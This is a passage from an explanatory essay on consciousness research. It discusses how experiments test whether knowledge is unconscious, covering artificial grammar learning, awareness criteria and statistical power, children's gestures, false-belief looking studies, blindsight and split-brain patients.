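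The experiment in which children solved equations while remembering a list of words is slight evidence against this explanation. Psychologists usually expect automatic processes outside consciousness not to interfere with other tasks, so if a second procedure was taking up the children's capacity, it was doing more than remaining available for attention. But those children were not explaining their answers at the time. The theory also rests largely on experiments with stimuli on screens, and a procedure that a child comes up with herself may behave differently.

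Other disagreements in the table would remain even if researchers knew all of this. Suppose a girl could use the procedure on paper whenever it was helpful, but could say nothing about it and never thought of herself as using it. She would meet Chalmers's criterion and probably Block's, but not the requirement of a report in words or Rosenthal's requirement of a higher-order thought. Further experiments on her would not show which of these is the right meaning of "conscious". Block makes the same point about his decision not to count blindsight guesses as access. He says that access comes in various degrees and kinds, that there is "no right or wrong here", and that he chose the notion his argument needed.

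Suppose another girl mentions the procedure as soon as someone asks about it. On the reportability criterion, she was probably able to report it all along. A workspace theorist could say that it was preconscious and that the question drew her attention to it. Stich would still want to know whether she already had the belief or formed it in response to the question. Her answer alone would not settle this, but if she had already been drawing other conclusions from the procedure, that would be some evidence that she had the belief before she was asked.

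### Animals and infants

A requirement of verbal report would exclude chimpanzees and young infants, a result that Block and Chalmers avoid by not requiring speech.

Researchers who rely on reports have a different reply. They use adults' reports to find out what happens in the brain when someone is conscious of something, then look for the same activity in creatures that cannot talk. Dehaene says that conscious access has similar basic mechanisms in humans and other animals, and that the signatures researchers have found in both can help detect consciousness in patients with brain damage. He also expects the workspace to carry a full code for whatever a person is conscious of, even when no one asks for a report. As an example of self-knowledge without speech, he cites an experiment with 20-month-olds and says that infants who don't know something may turn to their mothers for help.

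This answers the objection by treating report as a way to identify consciousness, not as part of what consciousness is. It therefore undermines any argument that the pointing child is unaware of her idea simply because she has not reported it. In 2007, Block raised a difficulty for this method. Researchers who start from people who can report must decide whether the brain activity that makes report possible is part of consciousness or only accompanies it. If they count it as part, any state without it will be unconscious by definition.

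The difficulty is less severe for a child who can talk than for a chimpanzee. Researchers could compare her brain activity when she expresses an idea in both gesture and speech to her brain activity when she expresses one only in gesture. They would still have to work out whether any difference came from her awareness or from her preparing to speak.

*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) proposes that access builds on experience, so if what animals and young children can do shows signs of access, that is evidence that they have experiences. The proposal also allows for experience without access, so a creature that shows no access might still have experiences.

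Rosenthal's criterion may rule out conscious beliefs in some children who can already talk. Stich notes that toddlers can agree with a statement they believe but often cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?" If this is because they have no thoughts about their own beliefs, then those beliefs are not conscious on Rosenthal's view. But they may have such thoughts and not understand the question.

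### When wide use is not enough

A criterion that does not require report may count too much information as conscious. Stored information about the rules of grammar influences what people say, what they understand and which sentences they accept, yet hardly anyone would say that ordinary speakers are aware of those rules. The visual system estimates distance by comparing the images from the two eyes, and people are aware of the depth they see but not of the comparison.

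The philosopher Gilbert Harman went far in this direction, though about belief rather than consciousness. He argued that there is some reason to say that people believe the data reaching their retinas, because they use the data in inference, as they use beliefs. Stich replied that even if perception does involve inference, people may also make inferences from states that are not beliefs. The states that people can become aware of and reason from freely would still differ from the rest, so if we called them all beliefs, we would need a new word for the difference.

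Stich's reply suggests answering the general objection by distinguishing how many effects information has from how many ways the person can use it. A rule of grammar may affect what a speaker says in every conversation, but the speaker can't combine it with an unrelated belief to reach a new conclusion. Block's restriction to rational control and Chalmers's emphasis on deliberate behaviour similarly exclude responses that information triggers without the person's direction.

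These restrictions make the criterion circular if "deliberate" means "consciously chosen", because a researcher would have to know what is conscious before applying it. The terms need an independent test, such as whether the person can use the information for an unfamiliar purpose or stop using it when it becomes unhelpful, as the adults in the Tower of Hanoi study failed to do.

Workspace theorists have to explain evidence that unconscious stimuli have surprisingly wide effects. Dehaene describes research by Simon van Gaal in which stimuli that people did not consciously perceive influenced how they held back responses and switched between tasks, two kinds of control that psychologists usually associate with consciousness. Dehaene answers that the effects are tiny and that a brief burst of activity that fails to ignite the workspace can explain them. If he is right, influence on high-level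 control is not sufficient for consciousness. Other small differences in behaviour, such as the half-point difference in the children's ratings, could have the same kind of explanation.

*Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) raises a different objection, that workspace theory explains how information becomes available but tends to conflate this availability with what it is like to have an experience. This objection matters less for the pointing child, because the dispute about her is over access.

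*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* argues that successful discrimination in a novel task, or in one that requires strategy, can be good evidence of access consciousness without a verbal report, and that self-report may be the less sensitive measure. Rating other people's answers was probably novel for most of the nine-year-olds, so on this view their ratings would be evidence that they had access to the procedures they had expressed only in gestures.

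The same reasoning would suggest, implausibly, that ordinary speakers have access to the rules of their grammar. Stich observes that people with no training in grammar soon learn from a few examples to sort new sentences consistently into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. That task is unfamiliar too.

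## How can an experiment show that knowledge is unconscious?

People can sort sentences by rules they cannot state, but they learned those rules in early childhood, and it is too late to find out what they were aware of at the time. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber got around this by making up small grammars for strings of letters. He could expose adults to one of these in a single session and question them straight away. Reber, Batterink and colleagues, in *Implicit Learning*, describe his method as an attempt to create a laboratory version of language learning. (Their first author is Paul Reber, the neuroscientist who reviewed the field in 2013.)

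In most later experiments, researchers likewise give people a task that they can do well only if they have learned something, then test whether they are aware of what they learned. If their performance shows knowledge and the awareness test does not, psychologists call the result a dissociation. A dissociation is better evidence of unconscious knowledge the more reliably the awareness test detects conscious knowledge, because the argument relies on the test finding none. Paul Reber traces much of the controversy over implicit memory to the impossibility of proving a negative.

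### Letter strings and a sugar factory

An artificial grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the start to an exit spells out a grammatical string, such as MVT or VXVRXR. Arthur Reber had people memorise some of these strings without mentioning that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules, but not what the rules were, and asked them to judge whether each of 44 strings was grammatical. They were right 79% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but they could not say what the rules were. In later experiments, people have typically been right about 65% of the time.

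Even using performance to measure what people have learned requires care. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reports that untrained people do not judge the strings at random. They favour some strings because of features unrelated to the grammar, and people who have studied grammatical strings don't share these biases. So the difference between a trained and an untrained group is a poor measure of what the trained group learned. Control groups who had studied randomised strings were less biased.

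In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, a player chose how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and the computer showed how much sugar the factory had produced. The goal was to reach 9,000 tons and stay there. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the output was twice the number of workers, minus the previous output, plus a random −1, 0 or 1.

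This rule is simple, but its effects are confusing. Suppose output is at 6,000 tons and a player hires 900 workers. Ignoring the random part, the factory then makes 18 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If she keeps the same 900 workers, output falls to 18 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and continues to alternate between the two amounts. If output had started at 9,000 tons, 900 workers would have kept it there.

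With practice, players got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Explaining the rule to them improved their answers but not their control. This looks like evidence for two kinds of knowledge, one for running the factory and one for talking about it.

### Two demands on a test of awareness

In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed experiments on grammars, control tasks, conditioning and reaction times. They judged the awareness tests by two criteria and concluded that none of the experiments had satisfactorily established unconscious learning.

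The information criterion requires researchers to test people's awareness of the information that actually improved their performance. Some experiments from the 1950s tested awareness of the wrong information. Experimenters asked people to say any words they liked, and murmured "umhmm" after each plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns, but could not report that the murmur followed plurals. In 1961 Donelson Dulany showed that they were knowingly following a different rule, which was to keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who heard the murmur after "emeralds" and kept naming jewels would probably say another plural next, such as "rubies".

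An awareness test meets the sensitivity criterion if it can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least detect it as well as the performance test does. If it is less sensitive, people may be using conscious knowledge that the awareness test misses. Free description is a relatively insensitive test. In 1978 Thomas Nelson found that recognition tests detected learned items that people could not recall, while recall tests did not detect items that people failed to recognise. People describing a task afterwards also lack the sights and movements that might jog their memory. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as similar as possible and changing only the instructions.

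An experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues failed on both counts. A target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and its position on the seventh trial of each set depended on where it had been on four of the first six. People responded faster on the seventh trial as they worked through 4,608 sets, and slowed down when the researchers changed the rules. None of them could state a rule, but to count as aware, they had to specify a full sequence of four positions and the position that followed. The sixth position alone helped predict the seventh. When the sixth target was in one particular quadrant, for example, the seventh was twice as likely to appear in some quadrants as in others. People could have sped up by learning partial patterns like this, and the researchers would not have counted them as aware even if they had reported every one. People also had to recall what they had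 learned without the screen and keys in front of them.

The sugar factory task raises the same problem. According to Dienes and Perner, players seem to build up a look-up table of which action worked in which situation. Questions about the general rule would not reveal this knowledge even if players were fully conscious of it. Dienes and Perner add that players don't explicitly remember the situations in the table, which suggests that the knowledge may be implicit after all. But that evidence comes from asking players about the situations, not about the general rule.

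Researchers cannot simply ask people what they know while they are learning it, because people may learn from the question. In one study of how people come to like a picture by seeing it with another they already like, participants later recognised 18% of the pairings. When participants also had to report their expectations during learning, they recognised 77%.

Shanks and St. John insist that an experiment could meet their criteria. In 1992 Peter Lovibond showed people slides of flowers and mushrooms and followed one of the slides with an electric shock. They moved a pointer throughout to show how much they expected a shock, and he interviewed them at the end. Those who gave no sign of knowing which slide preceded the shock did not sweat more at that slide than at the others. If they had, the experiment would have been good evidence of unconscious learning.

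### What the grammar learners knew

People's inability to state the rules behind letter strings they have memorised is evidence of unconscious knowledge only if they learned the rules. *Synthetic grammar learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) proposed that they instead consciously learn fragments of the strings, mainly pairs of letters. After people had studied the strings, the researchers asked them how familiar various pairs looked. Only three of 25 pairs from the strings seemed less familiar than any new pair. People were also good at rejecting new strings that contained a forbidden pair, but poor at rejecting strings that put permitted pairs in a forbidden order, as expected if they knew little beyond the pairs.

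Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, showed participants the start of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The participants' answers revealed enough knowledge to account for how well they classified whole strings, but their free descriptions of the grammar revealed less.

Knowledge of fragments cannot explain everything people learn. Gerry Altmann and colleagues found that people who had studied letter strings could classify sequences of musical tones that followed the same grammar. The improvement was only about five percentage points, but knowing that T often follows M doesn't help people classify tones. Shanks and St. John suggest that people may have noticed something simple, such as that the first two items are never the same, and could have said so if asked. Their suggestion is plausible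 but needs testing.

Defenders of unconscious knowledge also argue that someone who picks the right letter to follow VXT may be relying on the same unconscious knowledge that helps her classify strings, so her success does not show that she is aware of it. Shanks and St. John answer that choosing a letter without time pressure looks like a clear case of conscious reflection. They add that if such tests don't count, only verbal reports are left, and those can hardly meet the sensitivity criterion. But they admit that they are assuming only conscious knowledge affects the test, and that this assumption may be false.

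This explains part of the disagreement between laboratories. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* observes that researchers who believe some knowledge can never become conscious usually rely on verbal descriptions, which resemble recall tests. Their critics use tests that resemble recognition tests.

### Thresholds, guesses and confidence

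The two sides also set different thresholds for awareness. A person is below the objective threshold if she cannot tell two things apart better than chance. She is below the subjective threshold if she believes she is only guessing, however good her guesses are. A blindsight patient who guesses correctly is therefore aware of the stimulus by the objective standard but not by the subjective one. The objective threshold rules out unconscious knowledge that is good enough to guide a direct choice, while the subjective threshold requires trusting people's judgements about themselves.

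Dienes and Perner choose the subjective threshold because they hold that a person's knowledge is conscious only if she thinks of herself as having it. Dienes and three colleagues had turned this idea into two tests in 1995. In both, people rate their confidence after each decision. They meet the guessing criterion if they do better than chance when they say they are guessing. They meet the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when right than when wrong.

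Imagine two people who each classify a large number of strings and use three levels of confidence equally often:

| | Correct when "guessing" | Correct when "fairly sure" | Correct when "certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Ben | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Anna and Ben are both right 65% of the time. Anna meets both criteria for unconscious knowledge, because she does better than chance when she thinks she is guessing, and her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy. Ben meets neither criterion, because he does no better than chance when he thinks he is guessing, and he can tell which of his answers are likely to be right.

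Dienes and Perner, citing a 1997 review by Dienes and Berry, report that people often resemble Anna in the first respect and sometimes in the second. They add that the zero-correlation criterion applies only if people know more about some strings than about others. Someone who applied one partly correct rule to every string would have no reason to feel more confident about her correct answers, even if she could recite the rule. To check whether people's knowledge does vary between strings, researchers have them judge the same strings repeatedly. People are more consistent about the strings they tend to get right.

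Confidence can change with practice. Carl Martin Allwood and colleagues found that learners met the guessing criterion on a short version of the task. On a longer version with a different grammar, their confidence matched their accuracy well, and their guesses were no better than chance. Dienes and Perner suggest that these learners may have become conscious of knowing which strings were grammatical but not of knowing the grammar. Alternatively, they may have inferred that they knew an answer from how quickly it came to them. On the higher-order theory, such a conscious inference would not make the original knowledge conscious.

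A simpler problem is that people use "guess" differently. If a person says she is guessing whenever she is less than 70% sure, some of her "guesses" will draw on conscious knowledge and will be better than chance. Dienes and Perner reply that people's ideas about their own minds are part of what researchers are trying to explain. That is reasonable, but her success on those guesses still doesn't show that her knowledge is unconscious. The zero-correlation criterion is less vulnerable to this problem, because a cautious person can still be more confident when she is right.

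Researchers can avoid self-assessment by asking people not to use what they know. James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed a word and then asked people to complete a word fragment with anything except that word. People avoided the word when it was shown for long enough to see, but when the flash was very short, they used it more often than people who had not been shown it. In button-pressing experiments, people who had practised a hidden sequence kept producing parts of it after the experimenter told them to break the pattern.

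Failing to hold information back suggests a lack of conscious control, but success does not prove awareness. Dienes and Perner point to people who, under hypnosis, follow a suggestion to leave out the number 4 when counting. They say "1, 2, 3, 5, 6" while insisting that they are doing nothing unusual. They override a strong habit without seeming to know it.

### Betting on an answer

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed replacing confidence ratings with bets. People made a decision, then staked a small or a large amount of money on it. Someone who knows she is probably right should stake the large amount. The researchers tested a blindsight patient, people who had learned an artificial grammar, and people playing a card game called the Iowa gambling task. In each case, they found good decisions that people did not back with large bets, and took this as a sign that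 the knowledge behind the decisions was unconscious.

Bets give people a reason to use what they know, and they are easier to explain to someone who has never thought about degrees of confidence. But a small bet may reflect dislike of losing money. Suppose the stakes are £1 and £10, and a woman knows that she is right 65% of the time. She would gain an average of £3 from each large bet and 30p from each small one, but she might still choose the small bet because she would lose £10 on about a third of the large ones. In 2010, Dienes and Anil Seth compared wagering with verbal confidence ratings. They found that wagering was no more sensitive to conscious knowledge and that people's aversion to risk affected their bets. They recommended a form of gambling in which people cannot lose.

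Researchers had already disputed what players are aware of in the Iowa gambling task. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues gave healthy adults and patients with brain damage four decks of cards. Each card in two of the decks paid $100, but occasional penalties produced a net loss of $250 over every ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card but produced a net gain of $250 over every ten. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before reaching for the bad ones, before they could explain which decks were better. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals had guided their choices.

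Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more specific questions. They asked players to rate each deck, estimate its average win or loss, and say which deck they would choose if they could draw from only one. Players who chose well nearly always reported enough knowledge to justify their choices. On this evidence, the original questions had been too vague to meet the sensitivity criterion. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their theory was about how emotion helps people decide and did not require the knowledge to be unconscious. This reply defends the theory but gives up the claim that the knowledge was unconscious, which was the most striking part of the original result.

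Better questions may also direct players' attention to the differences between the decks, so they do not completely settle whether the knowledge is unconscious. Persaud and colleagues found that players who had to answer questions like Maia and McClelland's took less time to begin betting well. Maia and McClelland showed that players can know which decks are better by the time they choose well, but it is harder to show that players would have known this if no one had asked.

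### When the awareness test is too weak

Even a well-designed test can miss conscious knowledge if it has too few questions. Suppose a woman has enough conscious knowledge to answer a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, and a researcher asks her 20 such questions. Someone who was only guessing would get 14 or more right nearly 6% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time, so she needs 15 to beat chance by the usual 5% standard. She will get that many only about 13% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher will find no significant evidence of awareness and may wrongly report that she had no conscious knowledge. With 100 questions, she would need 59 correct answers and would succeed about 62% of the time.

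Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, found this problem throughout research on contextual cuing, a task in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, the experimenter usually asks which arrangements they have seen before, or where the T would be in an arrangement that no longer has one. If people do no better than chance, researchers conclude that they learned the arrangements unconsciously.

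The review covered 73 studies and 181 analyses of awareness tests. People did significantly better than chance in 21.5% of the analyses, compared with the 5% at most that would be expected if no one was aware. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which is small but clearly above zero. A typical test had 16 participants, which gave it only about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Researchers would need 84 participants to have an 80% chance.

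Pooling only the nonsignificant results still produced an effect of 0.16. *Regressive research*, which discusses the same analysis, states that this figure is based on 67 experiments. All of them had reported that participants were unaware.

Vadillo and colleagues argue that awareness could explain a large improvement in search speed and still barely show in a recognition test, because the test is much less precise. Researchers time hundreds of searches but ask only a couple of dozen recognition questions. Vadillo and colleagues simulated people who recognised two of 12 repeated arrangements and guessed about the rest. Such people would say "seen before" to about 58% of the repeated arrangements and 50% of the new ones, a difference that a short test could easily miss.

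These results undermine many claims of unconscious learning, but they do not show that all the learning was conscious, although Vadillo and colleagues sometimes imply that it was. A small average effect could arise if people were aware of a few arrangements and learned others unconsciously. The reply about contamination also applies here, because unconscious familiarity might help people guess which arrangements they had seen. Vadillo and colleagues also used a statistical method that can support a finding of no awareness. Most individual results favored no awareness, but none did so strongly, while several strongly supported awareness.

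Some researchers try to avoid the problem by analysing only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. Faster search in this group does not show that they learned unconsciously, because people can score that low through bad luck. Vadillo and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 1,000 people whose search speed and recognition both depended on a single memory, with separate random errors in each. The whole group found the T about 100 milliseconds faster in repeated arrangements. Those who scored at or below chance on recognition, many of them through bad luck, were still about 70 milliseconds faster, although by design no one had a separate unconscious memory.

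*Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers could detect more awareness in the data they already collect by using different statistics. The usual t-test estimates the average for a wider population, but the question is whether anyone in this group was aware. If everyone is guessing, researchers can calculate exactly how much the scores should vary instead of estimating it. For example, if 20 people each answer 20 two-choice questions by guessing, their average will typically fall within about 2.5 percentage points of 50%. An average of 60% would be four times as far away, which is very unlikely to be luck.

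An ordinary t-test would probably catch that example too. The new method does better when only some people are aware, or when some score well above chance and others well below it, perhaps because they have mixed up the response buttons. To detect the second pattern, Lublinsky and colleagues add a test of whether individual scores are further from chance, in either direction, than luck alone would explain. They also offer a Bayesian version, which can provide evidence that no one was aware.

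Lublinsky and colleagues then reanalysed 79 effects from 15 papers on unconscious processing. The new and old tests agreed on 61 of them. In six cases, only the new tests found performance above chance, and in three, two of the older tests found it and the new ones did not. So the choice of statistics matters, but it would not have changed most of the conclusions. In some simulations where a quarter of the people were aware, more than 20% of runs of the Bayesian tests produced evidence that nobody was. Lublinsky and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what sort of awareness they want to detect, and to simulate whether their test would detect it.

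### Testing ideas that children only gesture

The gesture studies described earlier used few of these measures. The six explanations that Garber and colleagues collected were free descriptions, the least sensitive kind of awareness test. The rating task gave the children better cues, but they rated answers rather than methods. Their ratings also cannot serve as confidence ratings, because a child who marks 17 "Maybe Wrong" gives her verdict and her confidence in a single response. Researchers therefore cannot compare her confidence with the accuracy of a separate decision.

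The other measures would need some adapting. The table shows how researchers might use them with the pointing child, whose unspoken method of adding all the numbers gives 17. Each test needs a comparison group of children who have not expressed that method in speech or gesture.

| Measure | Possible test | Result that would suggest her idea is unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Describe several methods after her last explanation and ask which she had thought of | She picks adding all the numbers no more often than the comparison group does |
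| Guessing criterion | Ask her to choose the more sensible of two wrong answers, one of them from adding all the numbers, and to say whether she is guessing | She favours that answer more than the comparison group does, even when she says she is guessing |
| Zero correlation | Collect confidence ratings for many such choices | She favours that answer but is no more confident when she chooses it |
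| Wagering | Let her stake one or three stickers on each choice, with none to lose | She favours that answer but stakes no more on it |
| Exclusion | Ask for a wrong answer that she could not get by any method she can think of | She gives 17 more often than the comparison group does |

A positive result on the confidence or wagering tests would show only that she was unaware that one answer seemed better, or unaware of why it did. It would not show that she was unaware of the method. The recognition test covers the method itself, but she might get the idea from hearing the method described.

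All five tests also assume that her idea is a complete method. Researchers had looked for rules in what letter-string learners knew, but the learners turned out to know pairs of letters. Similarly, she may have noticed the 5 to the right of the equal sign without thinking of adding it to anything. If so, questions about adding all the numbers would fail the information criterion, and it would be fairer to ask whether she had noticed the second 5.

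Researchers would also need many more observations than they have had so far. An experiment might have 17 children with gesture-only procedures, as many as in the rating experiment, each choosing six times between equally plausible answers. If the children truly favoured the answer from their own gestured method 60% of the time, pooling their choices would reveal this preference in only slightly more than 60% of such experiments. Ten choices each would raise that to about 80%, but counting only the choices that children called guesses would lower it again.

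## When does a response without words count as a report?

A child who chooses between two answers, or bets a sticker on one, is answering a question without using words. But a child who points at a fourth number while talking about three may not be answering anything. Her gesture might only carry information, in the way that a man's wet umbrella shows others it is raining even if he hasn't told them. Much of the evidence for knowledge that people do not state comes from responses without words, and some of these may simply be reports that people make without speaking.

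### Looking at one place and pointing to another

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told young children a story about a mouse who puts his cheese in a box and goes away. While he is gone, another mouse moves the cheese to a second box. Each box has an exit beside it, so a child who expects the first mouse to look where he left the cheese should expect him at the exit by the first box. The experimenter wondered aloud where he would look, and from about the age of three most children glanced at that exit. When the experimenter asked them directly, many of the same children pointed to the other one, where the cheese now was.

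Perner and Dienes say that the pointing is a declarative act, "just like saying 'there'". The look only helps the child follow the story.

The commentators Sabbagh and Clegg suggested that three-year-olds understand the mouse's mistake but cannot stop themselves from giving the true location when someone asks. Perner and Dienes consider a related possibility, that the children are pointing to show the mouse where his cheese has gone. The pointing would then still be a report, but not an answer to the experimenter's question.

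Perner and Dienes doubt both explanations because of a follow-up experiment, later published in *Actions really do speak louder than words* (Garnham and Perner, 2001). Children had to move a mat to the place where the character would come out. Those who moved it at once chose the correct place about as often as they looked there, while those who hesitated were right less often. If poor self-control were the problem, the hasty children should have done worse. The children also all made the same movement with the same mat, but where they put it depended on whether they stopped to think, which suggests that the split is not between eyes and hands.

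A child might also have half believed the answer her gaze indicated. In *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?* (2001), Ted Ruffman and colleagues tested this by asking children aged three to five to bet counters on where a character would go. A child who was aware of two possible answers should have bet modestly on the one she gave. But the children bet very heavily on their answers, even though other conditions showed that their bets were sensitive to even small doubts.

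### What survived replication

The best-known study of anticipatory looking involved no questions. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed two-year-olds films in which a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes and a woman reached for it through the window above. In the last film, the puppet took the ball away while the woman was facing away. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked at the window above the box where she would wrongly expect the ball to be. The study became one of the main pieces of evidence that children understand mistaken beliefs long before they can answer questions about them.

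Two of the original authors helped repeat the experiment. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed the original films, with one sound changed, to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Like the first team, they analysed only children who had correctly anticipated the woman's reach in a practice film where she was not mistaken. Of the 90 children with usable data, 49 passed, about as many as would if they had looked at random. Only 22 of those 49 looked first to the correct side in the final film.

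The films did not reliably lead children to predict anything, so Kampis and colleagues stress that their result cannot show that two-year-olds lack the ability. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which even adults did not look at the correct place if the object had moved to the other box. Those adults could presumably have said where the character would go. A person's gaze can therefore fail to show something she knows and could easily report.

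Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of wordless test, and also failed to replicate the original results with anticipatory looking or with an interaction-based task. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), a team that included Perner himself, reported another failed replication in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*.

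The largest project, ManyBabies 2, used new cartoons of a chase and began with a simpler distinction, between a chaser who knows where the other character is hiding and one who does not. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report that the looks of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the predicted way. In *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, Zimmer (2025) reports that the toddlers tended to look towards the real hiding place in both cases, and did so more when the chaser did not know it. No one had predicted that pattern, and it is hard to explain.

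Most of these studies tested children younger than those who looked one way and pointed another, and did not ask them anything. The gap in three-year-olds has some independent support from researchers in mainland China, who found it in 192 Mandarin-speaking three- and four-year-olds, even when they asked the question with a Mandarin verb that means "to think falsely". But when Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues followed children over time using Southgate's films, they found that the children's looking reflected a character's belief at four but not at two or three. Children also start to answer the question correctly at about four, so correct looking may not come before correct answers. The three-year-old's glance is still a good example of a response that is not a report, but we can no longer be sure that it shows knowledge the child has before being able to express it.

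### Hitting a target and judging where it is

Adults can also act on information that conflicts with their judgement. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman showed people a spot of light inside a rectangular frame. When the frame was to the left of centre, a spot straight ahead looked further right than it was, and people misjudged its position if they had to choose from a set of alternatives. About half could still jab a finger at it accurately if they did so at once. If they had to wait several seconds, the illusion affected their aim too.

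The effect of the delay fits Perner and Dienes's suggestion about why some knowledge may never become explicit. The visual system may use a representation so briefly that it guides a movement but disappears before the person can represent anything as a fact.

Paul Dassonville and Jagdeep Bala offered a simpler explanation in 2004. They proposed that the frame shifts a person's sense of where straight ahead is. If it shifts this sense two degrees to the left, a spot that is really straight ahead will seem two degrees to the right. But if the person aims two degrees to the right of what she takes to be straight ahead, her finger will land on the spot, because the two errors cancel. On this account, she uses the same distorted information to judge where the spot is and to jab at it, and her hand isn't guided by any information that she lacks.

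David Milner and Melvyn Goodale developed the best-known theory of this kind. They argued that one visual pathway in the brain, the ventral stream, supports recognition and judgement, while another, the dorsal stream, guides movements. Their main evidence came from D.F., a woman who had lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. When they asked her to turn a card to match the angle of a slot in a disc in front of her, she did little better than chance. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to nearly the right angle as her hand approached.

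D.F. held a card in both tasks. In the matching task, she had to use it to answer a question about the slot, which she could not do. In the posting task, she only had to put the card through the slot.

Goodale and colleagues found a weaker version of this in healthy people. A disc looks larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do, but people who reached for it opened their fingers to nearly the right width. Volker Franz and colleagues objected that people had compared two discs when judging size but had reached for only one when grasping. When they matched the tasks more closely, the illusion affected grip and judgement about equally. A later study of 144 people in four laboratories supported Franz. D.F.'s case is also disputed, because Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that her grasping became much worse when she could not feel the object at the end of each reach, so touch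 may have been correcting her aim. Her case is still better evidence than the illusions, but it may show less about vision than it first seemed to.

### Guesses about things unseen

Unlike D.F., patients with blindsight do answer the question. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues, who named the condition, tested a man known as D.B. in the 1970s. He could point to lights and tell some shapes apart in the blind part of his visual field, but he insisted he was guessing and was surprised to learn how well he had done.

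Some critics think such patients see something faint and are too cautious to call it seeing. Morten Overgaard and colleagues asked one patient to rate how clearly she saw each stimulus, instead of choosing between "seen" and "not seen", and her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight in general is degraded conscious vision. But caution alone may not explain every case. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested a patient known as G.Y. in ways that allowed for his reluctance to say yes. He was still better at choosing which of two intervals contained a stimulus than at saying whether one had appeared, a difference they did not find in people with normal vision looking at faint stimuli.

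Researchers have looked for the same split in animals, which cannot say that they saw nothing. Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys were trained to touch lights on a screen, and they did so accurately even in the affected half of their visual field. They then learned to press a separate button when no light appeared, but they also pressed it when a light appeared in the affected half. The commentators Nichols and Uller took this to mean that monkeys represent their own state of seeing or not seeing.

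Perner and Dienes suggest a less demanding interpretation, that the monkeys may have learned to press the button whenever nothing shiny appeared. In the affected half, they might detect where the light was, and that it was something to press, without detecting that it shone. Pressing the button would then be a report about the screen rather than about the monkey's own sight. Similarly, they suggest that a dolphin that escapes from a task when uncertain might do so because uncertainty is unpleasant, without representing itself as uncertain. They propose teaching animals to use different levers for events of different long-run probability, then testing whether the animals extend this use to single events. An animal that did so would be using the levers to rate its confidence.

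### A left hand that answers

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people who had undergone this operation. If a picture appeared to the left of where a patient was looking, it reached only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand and usually cannot speak. The patient would say he had seen nothing, while his left hand felt behind a screen and picked out the object in the picture.

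Gazzaniga later showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that a shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed, but he didn't mention the snow. People can therefore sincerely give a wrong explanation of their own wordless answers, so an experimenter who asks a child what her gesture meant may get a wrong explanation too.

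In 2017, however, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could indicate, by voice or with either hand, whether something had appeared on either side and roughly where. The patients still could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz objected that the two halves of the brain might still exchange information through other routes, for example if one half noticed a movement that the other had made. In 2025 researchers including Gazzaniga and Volz described a patient who could combine information from both sides almost normally with about a centimetre of the corpus callosum left. The surgery therefore does not always lead the left hand to contradict speech, and what such a contradiction means depends on which connections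 remain.

### Answering from inside a scanner

Some people with severe brain injuries cannot speak or move on request. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in what doctors call a vegetative state since a traffic accident five months earlier. They scanned her brain while telling her to imagine playing tennis or, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home. The two instructions produced activity in different brain areas, and her results looked like those of healthy volunteers.

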